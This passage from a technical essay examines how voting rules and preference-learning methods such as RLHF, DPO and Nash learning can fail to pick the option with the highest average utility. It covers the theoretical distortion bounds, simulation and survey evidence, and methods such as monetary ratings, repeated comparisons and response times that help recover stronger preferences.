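win rate of x against y − 1/2 ≤ T × (average utility of x) − C × (average utility of y).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is zero or more. The average utility of y is then at most T/C times that of x. Writing this ratio as f,

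f = T/C = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The value of f is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. When β is close to zero, the logistic curve is nearly straight and f is close to 1. When β is large, f is close to β/2, so it grows without limit as choices become error-free.

With two options, majority rule therefore has a distortion of at most f. The grant example comes close to this limit at β = 5.1, where the alternative wins narrowly, the ratio is 2.5 and f is 2.58. At β = 10, the alternative wins easily and the ratio is still 2.5, but f is 5.

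Gölz and colleagues get a value for β by supposing that someone choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the worst 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and f is 2.34, which would guarantee at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

### A population in which every vote is a tie

Gölz and colleagues also show that, with many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below f if each person makes only one comparison. Their proof uses a population in which a small minority cares a great deal about one option. The minority values option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values a at 0 and everything else at a small amount ε. The size of the minority is

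(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1),

which makes every win rate exactly one half.

With β = 5 and ε = 0.02, the minority is 4.8% of the population. Its members almost always choose a, which raises a's win rate by 2.4 percentage points. The other 95.2% choose against a slightly more than half the time, which lowers the win rate by the same 2.4 points. The average utility is 0.048 for a and 0.019 for each of the other options, a ratio of 2.53. As ε gets smaller, the ratio approaches f.

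In this population, every comparison is equivalent to a coin toss, so the data would look the same if the special option were b or c instead of a. No rule can therefore identify the special option better than chance. A random guess would be right half the time with two options, and the ratio would be 1.4, but with 100 options it is right 1% of the time, and the ratio is 2.49.

The argument can fail if people make two or more comparisons each and the data show which ones came from the same person. In the example, the minority chooses a over one option after another, which could reveal that a few people like it much more than the rest. But the bound still holds for rules that have at most a 1/m probability of selecting an option that loses every majority contest. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues increase the majority's utility for the other options very slightly. Option a then loses every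 contest, so these rules rarely select it even though it still has the highest average utility. Borda and the maximal lotteries described below both meet this condition.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the options in the cycle.

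For example, suppose x beats y with 55% of the vote, y beats z with 60%, and z beats x with 65%. The maximal lottery chooses x with probability 1/3, y with probability 1/2 and z with probability 1/6. Against x, it chooses y half the time and loses by 10 percentage points, and chooses z a sixth of the time and wins by 30, so its average margin is zero. Its average margins against y and z are also zero.

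The lottery is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each name an option and the payoff is the margin between the two in a vote. Both players have the same choices, so a player can always do at least as well as the opponent on average. A maximal lottery therefore gets at least half the vote against the option with the highest average utility. Because the bound on win rates is linear, it also holds when one side is a lottery:

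0 ≤ T × (average utility of the lottery) − C × (average utility of the best option).

The distortion of maximal lotteries is therefore at most f, which no rule within the scope of the coin-toss argument can improve on.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training language models. Developers use a model that predicts which of two answers people would choose, instead of one that scores each answer. They train the language model to win as many comparisons as possible against its strongest opponent, in practice by having it compete with versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is also f, no matter how often each pair appears in the comparison data. The guarantee assumes that the predicted win rates are right and that training reaches the equilibrium.

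Adding an exact copy of an option does not change the total probability that maximal lotteries give to the option and its copies, but it can change the winner under Borda. However, Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-duplicate can still change the lottery, no matter how similar it is to the original.

### Borda and Copeland

Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at most f² by applying the linear bound twice, once to the Borda winner and once to the option with the highest average utility. The result holds however often each opponent appears in the data, as long as every option faces the same mix of opponents. Alipour and Goyal prove an upper bound of 2f for the classic Borda rule, in which every pair counts equally. Their bound is lower than f² when f is greater than 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8. Below that, f² is the tighter bound, and it approaches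 1 as β approaches zero, while 2f approaches 2.

Gölz and colleagues also give a lower bound for Borda, which the table compares with the better of the two upper bounds.

| β | Maximal lotteries (f) | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

For large β, Borda's distortion is close to β, about twice that of maximal lotteries. The lower bound comes from populations like the following, with β = 10.

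| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 4.8% of people | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to 4.3% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Utility to 90.9% of people | 0 | 0 | Just over 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

Suppose the list also contains many copies of b, so nearly all comparisons are against b or a copy of it. Option c beats b by a tiny margin, for the same reason that a small minority could only tie in the coin-toss population. Option a ties with b, because the second group's preference for a offsets the first group's preference for b. Borda therefore ranks c first, even though a has eight times the average utility. Maximal lotteries never select c, because a beats it directly with 52% of the vote.

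Copeland, which counts how many majority contests each option wins, also has a distortion of at most 2f. Alipour and Goyal start from the fact that a Copeland winner W must either beat the best option B or beat some other option Y that beats B. If W beats B, the ratio of their averages is at most f. If W beats Y and Y beats B, applying the linear bound twice would give f². But Alipour and Goyal show that the two losses add up instead of multiplying:

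average utility of Y ≤ f × average utility of W,

average utility of B − average utility of Y ≤ f × average utility of W.

Adding the two lines shows that B's average is at most 2f times W's. The second line holds because Y must lose to W in the first contest and still beat B in the second. If W has a low average utility, Y can lose to it only if most people find Y barely better than a worthless option. Then Y could not beat an option whose average utility was much higher than its own.

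For large β, Copeland's distortion can also be close to β. Alipour and Goyal attribute this to Copeland ignoring the size of each victory. They prove that, at high β, no rule that chooses a single winner from win rates rounded to a fixed precision can guarantee a distortion much below 5β/8, but maximal lotteries achieve about β/2 by randomizing.

### Plurality's advantage disappears

These bounds for Borda and Copeland don't depend on the number of options, m, but plurality's distortion does. Alipour and Goyal show that it is at least about half the smaller of m and e^β.

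Suppose there are 100 options and β is 5. Option W has utility 1 for 2% of people and 0 for everyone else. The other 99 options have utility 0 for that 2% and 1 for everyone else. W's supporters rank it first about 60% of the time, which gives it 1.2% of the first-place votes. The other options split the remaining votes almost equally, so each gets about 1.0%. W wins with an average utility of 0.02, while any other option would have provided 0.98, 49 times as much. In a direct vote against any one of them, W would lose with less than 3% of the vote.

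At β = 5, Borda and Copeland lose at most a factor of about 5, so even a fairly small amount of noise reverses the classical ordering. Noise also hurts plurality veto, in which people vote for their favorites and then take turns removing votes from the options they like least. When costs are distances and rankings are error-free, no deterministic rule has lower distortion than plurality veto. With noisy rankings and utilities between 0 and 1, its distortion grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, found that when costs are distances, Copeland also does better with noisy votes than with error-free ones, while plurality veto gets worse as the number of options grows.

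### Why RLHF can lose much more

Without a limit on how much training can change a language model, RLHF would make it always give the answer with the highest fitted utility, which is the Borda winner. In practice, developers penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues represent this as a limit on the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The best achievable average utility is then the highest that any model within the limit can provide.

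Under this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three kinds of answer, shown here at β = 10.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 99.955% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 0.045% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Win rate against c | 0.035% | 0.050% | |

Almost every comparison in the data is against a version of c, so the fitted scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often because a tiny minority strongly prefers it. The majority's mild preference for a barely changes how often a beats c. The fit therefore scores b above a, although a would win 73% of the vote in a direct comparison.

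This would not matter if RLHF could move the probability to c, which has both the highest fitted score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. Moving all of the probability to b has a KL divergence of about ln 2, or 0.69, which is within a limit of 1. Moving a noticeable share to c would exceed the limit if c is rare enough initially. RLHF therefore moves the probability to b, although a has about 220 times the average utility. At β = 15, the same construction gives a ratio of about 22,000, while f is only 7.5.

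Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting, because it produces the same result. Nash learning avoids the problem by comparing only the models that satisfy the limit. In the example, the choice is then between a and b, and a wins the direct vote. Nash learning's distortion is therefore still f, measured against the best model within the limit.

The example depends on the comparison data consisting almost entirely of c, an answer the starting model almost never gives. Developers often collect comparisons of answers that the starting model wrote, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF's loss can still be exponential in that case.

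Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's loss can be unlimited at any β if some answers face different opponents from others. The fitted scores then need not follow a common Borda ranking, so the upper bounds for Borda do not apply.

### Model leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rank AI models the same way RLHF ranks answers. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and choose the better one. The leaderboard then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled votes. An AI model's average utility is how useful its answers are, averaged over users and their prompts.

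A leaderboard does not limit how far anything can move from a starting point, so the exponential result does not apply. If every AI model faced the same mix of opponents, the results for Borda would hold. At β = 5, another model on the list might then be about 3.5 times as useful on average as the top-ranked one, but no more than f² = 6.4 times, or 5.1 times if all pairs were compared equally often. For instance, a coding model that is extremely useful to a few programmers could rank below one that most people find slightly more pleasant to talk to.

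But LM Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the mix of opponents varies. Gölz and colleagues warn that this makes the ranking sensitive to which pairs users see, and that the loss could then be unlimited. They ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would be more reliable. With enough votes on every pair, both depend only on the win rates, not on how often each pair appears, so their bounds of f and 2f would still apply. However, a maximal lottery gives probabilities instead of a ranking, and Copeland often produces ties.

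### How to read a worst-case ratio

These bounds apply to every population that fits the assumptions, including ones that may never occur. A population reaches the bounds only with a precise balance between a few people who care a lot and many who care very little. In the coin-toss example, the minority is 4.8% of the population. If it were 10%, option a would win each of its contests, and maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland would all select a.

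A high ratio can also correspond to a small loss. In the same example, the best option has 2.5 times the utility of the others, but the difference is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio gets closest to f when ε is tiny, which is also when the loss is smallest.

The bounds become much tighter when people's favorites are similar. If everyone has the same favorite, it wins at least half of its comparisons with every other option, and maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland all select an option with the highest average utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this to approximate agreement. Let R be the average utility people would get if each received their own favorite, minus the highest average utility that any single option gives. The paper shows that a maximal lottery loses at most (f − 1) × R.

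Suppose β is 10, people would average a utility of 0.90 if each got their own favorite, and the best single option averages 0.88. Then R is 0.02, and a maximal lottery loses at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. Its average utility is at least 0.80, so the ratio is at most 0.88/0.80 = 1.1, compared with a worst case of 5.

The bounds also assume that β is the same for everyone and that the win rates are known. At β = 0.1, f is only 1.0008, but the comparisons are so noisy that the winner is hard to identify.

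## How often do the methods disagree in simulations and data?

Distortion describes how a voting rule performs on the worst population that fits a set of assumptions, which may be far from typical. To study more typical cases, researchers generate each voter's utility for every option, work out how each person would vote, and compare the winner with the option that has the highest average utility. Some count how often the two match. Others score the rule by the average utility it achieves, on a scale from 0% for choosing at random to 100% for always choosing the best option.

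### Random utilities

In the simplest model, every utility is an independent random draw. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) reports that Weber drew utilities from a uniform distribution in 1978. Weber found Borda's method much more effective than plurality with three or more candidates. Robert Bordley's 1983 simulations also used normal distributions and let voters' preferences be correlated.

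Majority rule makes mistakes in this model even with two options, x and y. Suppose utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and let d be a person's utility for x minus their utility for y. The size of d averages 0.33, and its standard deviation is 0.41. If we count a vote for x as +1 and a vote for y as −1, the correlation between a person's vote and d is 0.33/0.41, or about 0.82. In a large group, the vote margin and the average of d have the same correlation and are roughly normal. They therefore have the same sign with probability

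1/2 + arcsin(0.82)/π ≈ 80%.

Majority rule picks the option with lower average utility about a fifth of the time, but it still achieves 82% of the possible gain over a random choice. That gain is small, because the two options' average utilities typically differ by only about 0.02 in a group of 201 people. Pivato points out that all options in a large population of this kind have roughly the same average utility, so the choice of voting rule hardly matters.

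Adding more people does not raise the 80% figure, because neither option has an advantage in the underlying distribution. If everyone's utility for x were 0.05 higher, x would win the vote in a group of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time and would almost always have the higher average utility.

Agreement is likely in this model because the people who prefer x have about as much at stake, on average, as those who prefer y, so the vote and the average can disagree only when the vote is close. In the grant example, one side has ten times as much at stake as the other, so the vote and the average can disagree even when the vote is lopsided. A simulation that draws everyone's utilities independently from one symmetric distribution will almost never produce such a case in a large group.

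### Spatial simulations

*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) simulated elections with both random utilities and a spatial model, in which voters prefer candidates closer to their own position. Borda's method did well at both electing Condorcet winners and producing high average utility. So did Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Plurality did badly on both measures.

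The voting-reform site Accurate Democracy reproduces some of the figures for five candidates. With random utilities, Borda's method elected the Condorcet winner in 85% of the elections that had one, and plurality did so in 60%. The candidate with the highest total utility was the Condorcet winner in 78% of those elections. In the spatial elections, Borda's method elected the Condorcet winner 84% to 92% of the time. Plurality did so 57% to 81% of the time when candidates were as spread out as voters, but only 21% to 42% when candidates were half as spread out, because those near the center then split the first-place votes of the many voters around them.

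Merrill's simulations largely leave out unequal stakes, because they put every voter's utilities on the same range before adding them. With two options, each person's preferred one then counts as 1 and the other as 0, so the option most people prefer necessarily has the higher total. A low-income student's gain from the grant answer would count the same as a high-income student's loss, even if the gain were larger.

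Green-Armytage and colleagues ran similar simulations with three candidates and 99 voters, but did not rescale each voter's utilities to the same range. When voters and candidates differed on eight independent issues, the highest-scoring ranked rule awarded points by position, as Borda's does. With only one issue, every such rule did worse than the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner.

When candidates differ on a single issue, Borda's method can fail to pick the one with the highest average utility. Suppose voters' positions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the candidates stand at −0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The candidate at −0.4 is closest to the center, has the highest average utility, and beats the other two with 52% and 54% of the vote. But the candidate at 0.5 gets 71% against the one at 0.6, so its Borda score is 0.59, compared with 0.53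 for the candidate at −0.4. The candidate at 0.6 is nearly a duplicate of the one at 0.5 and raises its score, much as green helped red in the color example.

### Strategic voters

These simulations assume that people rank the candidates honestly, but *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) compares honest voters with voters who change the ranking they report when they expect to benefit. Each election has 201 voters and three candidates, and each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. Voters have only noisy information about how others rank the candidates.

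Borda's method elected the candidate with the highest total utility more often when people voted strategically than when they did not. The improvement was largest when voters with some rankings tended to like their second choice much more than voters with other rankings did. It could still occur when voters' information was unreliable or when only some types of voters were strategic.

The earlier 60/40 example shows why. If a second choice is worth only 0.2, option a has the higher average utility, but honest voting gives b the higher Borda score. The supporters of a, who rank b second, have little to lose by ranking it last instead, and a wins if more than a third of them do. If they valued b at 0.9, they would have much less reason to rank it last, and b would probably still win, with an average utility of 0.94.

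Lehtinen reached a similar conclusion about majority votes taken in sequence, where outcomes reflect the strength of voters' preferences only if they vote strategically. But strategic voting cannot help when there are just two options. For example, a low-income student can vote for the grant answer but cannot show how strongly they prefer it.

### Ratings of politicians

Surveys that ask people to rate politicians avoid some of the assumptions that simulations need. Researchers can treat the ratings as utilities and work out how each person would vote.

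*The Relative Efficiency of Approval and Condorcet Voting Procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) compared voting methods using American surveys from the presidential elections of 1972 to 1984. Approval voting and a Condorcet method chose candidates with very similar average utilities, while plurality chose candidates with significantly lower average utilities.

Green-Armytage and colleagues used a much larger source, the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey. They took every set of three politicians from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008 and treated the people who had rated all three as the voters. This produced 126,637 elections. The table shows how often each rule elected the politician with the highest average rating.

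| Rule | Elected the highest-rated politician |
|---|---|
| Highest average after giving everyone's ratings the same range | 95.5% |
| Borda | 95.4% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% |
| Black's method | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 90.3% |
| Favorite of one randomly chosen voter | 51.8% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same people's pairwise choices would match Borda's 95.4% if every pair were compared equally often. The pattern across rules was similar in 847 elections based on American surveys.

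The first row of the table suggests why the rules sometimes fail. The method in that row rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, so ratings of 5, 3 and 2 for three politicians become 1, 0.33 and 0. This keeps the relative gaps between a person's ratings but removes differences in how widely people spread them. Borda's method discards the relative gaps as well, yet it does only 0.1 percentage points worse, so knowing how close a person's second choice is to their first adds very little here. Most of the remaining disagreement arises because people who use more of the scale have more influence on the average.

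Those people may care more about politics, or they may just give more extreme ratings. Green-Armytage and colleagues do not know how comparable the ratings are between people. If the differences in spread come from how people use the rating scale rather than how much they have at stake, the methods may agree more often than the table suggests.

There is also less evidence than the number of elections suggests, because the elections overlap. One survey covered 21 politicians and produced 1,330 elections, while another covered 11 and produced 165. Because the researchers inferred the votes from the ratings, the comparison leaves out any difference between how people rate politicians and how they vote.

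### The 2023 reward-model experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran two of the early experiments on this question in machine learning. The first was the synthetic test described earlier, in which people disagreed only about the options from 0.8 up. The fitted scores were highest just below 0.8. Choosing that option instead of the best one, at 1, would lower average utility by a fifth.

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of one score. One version estimates a mean and a variance for each option. To predict how often people will choose a over b, it calculates the chance that a random draw from a's distribution is higher than one from b's. In the synthetic test, this version correctly assigned high variances to the options people disagreed about.

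This method also gives a measure of disagreement for a whole dataset, called explained variance:

r² = variance of the options' means / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

In the synthetic test, the true utilities give an r² of about 0.34, whereas r² would be 1 if everyone agreed. Only a fifth of the options are disputed, but disagreement about them accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

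The second experiment used the Anthropic dataset in which people judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The user's request usually revealed which standard applied, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly involved requests meant to provoke harmful answers. A reward model could therefore learn from the request which standard to use. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5's labels matched the original labels 63% of the time when both used the same standard.

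The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Training data | Explained variance (r²) | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
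| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The r² values come from the version of distributional preference learning that estimates means and variances, and the other columns are for ordinary reward models. Pooling the labels from the two standards lowered r², so the method detected the conflict without information about which standard produced each label.

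A low r² shows disagreement in the comparisons, but it cannot show whether the fit ranks options differently from average utility. The two populations in the earlier impossibility proof produce identical comparisons, so they have the same r², even though the option with higher average utility differs between them.

The 25.1% figure has a similar limitation. The pooled model preferred the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs, but nobody measured how much helpfulness was worth relative to harm, so we can't tell in how many pairs average utility would have favored the safe answer. The researchers also mixed two conflicting standards in equal parts, so the result doesn't cover conflicts between a minority with a lot at stake and a majority with a little.

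The second version of distributional preference learning preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when answers were judged by their average estimated utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this to 13.4% by judging each answer near the bottom of its estimated range of utilities instead, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. But the same approach would reject the grant answer even if the estimated ranges were exactly right, because that answer is worth −1 at the bottom of its range and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone.

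### Simulated raters and fitted utilities

With simulated raters, researchers know everyone's preferences in advance and can check how well a reward model learns them. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred short answers, 20 preferred detailed ones, and 20 preferred technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons between answers to 20 prompts.

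A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted 56.2% of one group's choices and about 41% and 40% of the other two groups' choices. Sorting the comparisons into three clusters and training a separate model on each raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate, but the best-served group, which they call the majority, had the same number of raters as each of the other two. The pooled model also did slightly worse than a coin toss overall, so it had learned very little about anyone's preferences. The test used a quarter of the raters, or roughly 240 comparisons. If these were split evenly between the groups, the 15.9-point gap would be about two standard errors.

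The experiment suggests that one model can serve groups with conflicting tastes poorly, and that separating the groups can help. It cannot show how much average utility is lost by pooling them, because the raters have preferences but no stakes. Researchers could measure the loss exactly by giving simulated raters stakes. This would test whether real training procedures behave as the theory predicts, especially with limited data. But it would not show how common cases like the grant example are, because the researchers would choose the size of the minority and how much it could gain.

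*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. It models each person's utility as a weighted sum of an option's features and compares ways of combining these utilities.

The model assumes Bradley–Terry choices with the same β for everyone, so it cannot distinguish higher stakes from closer attention. Utilities estimated this way can show what different methods would choose if the assumption were true, but they can't test it because they don't measure stakes independently.

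### Evidence on minority-benefit options

None of these studies identifies a real minority-benefit option and measures what each side gains or loses. The grant example is hypothetical. The German surveys come closest to measuring how often the methods disagree, but they are about politicians, and the roughly 5% of elections in which Borda's method failed do not necessarily involve a minority with a lot at stake. These studies provide no comparable estimate for answers written by AI models.

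A direct test would need many people to rate the same answers and compare them in pairs. Researchers could then check whether average ratings, majority votes and fitted scores rank the answers in the same order. They would also need enough people from the minority in question, and a way to check the ratings against real outcomes, such as whether students who read about the grant applied for it.

Ratings alone could miss the cases that matter most, because the scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose low-income students rate the grant answer 100 out of 100 and the alternative 20, while high-income students rate them 60 and 70. The grant answer then has the higher average by 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. But if high-income students use more of the scale and rate the answers 40 and 70, the alternative has the higher average by 8 points. Low-income students could not correct this by rating the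 grant answer higher, because they have already given it the maximum.

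## What extra information recovers average utility?

Pooled comparisons cannot show whether the grant answer has higher average utility than the alternative, because populations with different averages can produce the same comparisons. Developers can better estimate the average by collecting ratings, recording which comparisons came from the same person, timing people's choices, or making people give something up to have more influence. All of these methods need assumptions about how people behave.

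### A more flexible model of the same comparisons

With the distributional preference learning method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, developers need only pooled comparisons. The version that estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training finds the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely. The standard deviations represent disagreement between people, not uncertainty from a small sample, so they do not shrink to zero as data accumulate.

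The means can still be far from average utility. If the grant answer has only one alternative and wins 20% of the time, its mean must be lower than the alternative's by 0.84 times the square root in the formula. No choice of standard deviations can make its mean higher than the alternative's, although its true average utility is higher by 1.2. Normal distributions are symmetric, so this version cannot represent an answer that gives a few people a large gain and most people a small loss.

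A second version can, by estimating the probability of each value in a list of evenly spaced utilities. For example, it could give the grant answer a 20% chance of being worth 10 and an 80% chance of being worth −1, with the alternative always worth 0. But a value of 2 instead of 10 would fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons don't favor either estimate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers look closely at the answers with the most estimated disagreement. Developers could also use these estimates to decide which answers are worth paying for ratings or other information about.

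### Ratings in money

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers to compare more than 25,000 pairs of AI answers and state how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The labelers reported that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer per pair than just choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then used least squares to fit scores so that the difference between two answers' scores matched the stated amount as closely as possible.

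They chose money because a rating of 5 out of 5 does not necessarily mean an answer is five times as good as one rated 1. If utility is linear in money, $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Money also has no maximum, unlike a 100-point scale. In their example, one AI model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and another improves the style of two other answers, which is worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first provides more total value, 100 versus 0.4.

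To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated amounts and another on choices alone, then used both to predict held-out stated amounts. The first model's mean squared error was about 56% lower. This suggests that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that a Bradley–Terry fit does not capture. But nobody paid the amounts they stated, and the test compares the predictions with other stated amounts, not with an independent measure of utility.

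People may also use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This can reduce the effect of wealth. In the earlier example, low-income students offered $5 for information about the grant and high-income students offered $2 for something else, which gave an average of −0.6. Suppose that across many questions, low-income students' offers have a standard deviation of $1 and high-income students' offers have one of $4. Dividing by these turns the two offers into 5 and 0.5, and the average becomes

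0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

But the division can also remove real differences in stakes. If low-income students had more to gain from every answer, perhaps because they could not afford a private admissions adviser, all their amounts would be larger and the division would cancel the difference. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by trying to learn only the developer's preferences, instead of combining the interests of different people.

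If people know that a company will average their ratings, they can also gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose 20% of students rate the grant answer 10 and the other 80% rate it −10. The average is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and the rating system has become a majority vote. Hired labelers have less reason to exaggerate because they may never use the product, but for the same reason they may not know how much an answer would matter to a low-income student.

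### Two comparisons from the same person

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how developers can use records that link two comparisons to the same person, even without a name. Let d be a person's utility difference between two answers, and let d̄ be its average over people. With β = 1, the standard Bradley–Terry fit treats the win rate as σ(d̄), but the actual win rate is the average of σ(d). These differ because the logistic curve bends. A closer approximation is

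win rate ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) × (variance of d),

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The standard fit uses only the first term. The paper calls adding the second term a first-order correction.

It is impossible to estimate the variance from one anonymous comparison per person, because an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the people strongly prefer each option. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes these cases, since indifferent people would give the same answer both times only about half the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat their choice.

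More generally, someone who chooses an answer with probability p chooses it twice with probability p², if the two choices are independent. The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average p. Dividing this variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope at d̄ approximates the variance of d.

In the earlier version of the grant example with utilities divided by ten, the grant answer wins 52.6% of comparisons at β = 1. A student asked twice would choose it both times with probability 28.7%, compared with 27.7% if all students were alike. The correction uses this gap to raise the estimate of the average difference from 0.105 to 0.110, closer to the true value of 0.12.

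With the original utilities of 10 and −1, the correction makes the estimate worse, moving it from −0.34 to −0.55 when the true average is 1.2. The approximation works only when people's utility differences are not too far from the average. Here, with two options, the correction enlarges the fitted gap to make up for shrinkage caused by disagreement, but disagreement has reversed the gap's sign.

The correction can change the ranking when there are more options. The paper's simulation had 40 possible answers and three equally common types of people. Standard direct preference optimization favored answers near the middle type's favorite, although answers near the other two types' favorites had higher average utility. The corrected version favored the answers with higher average utility.

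The paper trains a second model on pairs of different comparisons to predict how often the same person would make any two choices, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. This requires extra training, and the correction depends on how well the second model predicts repeated choices, which may not appear in its training data.

### Comparisons from every type of person

If a developer can get someone of every type to compare each pair, the same paper gives a method that recovers average utility exactly with enough data. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the odds that a person chooses x over y are eᵈ, where d is their utility for x minus their utility for y. Multiplying everyone's odds gives the odds that they all choose x rather than all choose y. These odds equal e raised to the sum of the utility differences, so taking their logarithm and dividing by the number of people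 gives the average utility difference.

If each group has one low-income and four high-income students, their utility differences for the grant answer add up to 10 − 4 = 6. Unanimous groups therefore favor the grant answer by e⁶ to 1, or about 403 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds, divided by five, is 6/5 = 1.2, the correct average. But only about 0.5% of the groups are unanimous, and the method discards the rest.

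With more than three types of people, this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The paper proves that any such method guaranteed to find the best policy with enough data must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

The researchers also tested the method by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model using three types of simulated people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. To get these labels, they repeatedly simulated the three types' choices until all three agreed. This is easy in a simulation but would be expensive with real people.

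A less wasteful approach is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data, but the developer must know each person's type, collect enough comparisons from every type, and train and store several models.

These methods still assume that everyone has the same β. Otherwise, people who choose more consistently count for more.

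### Response times

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) measures strength of preference by how long people take to choose. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology and neuroscience. In this model, a person choosing between x and y accumulates evidence. The running total starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but drifts toward the option with higher utility at a rate equal to the utility difference, d. The person chooses x if the total reaches a threshold b first, and y if it reaches −b first.

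If we ignore the response times, these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. The table shows the model's predictions for b = 0.5, or β = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Utility difference | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.005 |

A stronger preference produces a faster choice because the evidence moves more directly toward one threshold. Once the utility difference reaches 10, the choice probability is so close to 1 that it can barely rise, but the average response time keeps falling. Response times can therefore distinguish between large utility differences that produce nearly identical choice probabilities.

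To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues count each choice of x as +1 and each choice of y as −1, multiply each value by a weight that depends on how long the choice took, and average the results. They prove that exactly one smooth weight function makes the expected result equal d for every value of d. When b is 0.5, a choice that takes 0.05 units of time has a weight of 8.0. The weight falls to 3.0 at 0.1, 0.3 at 0.25, and less than 0.01 at 0.5.

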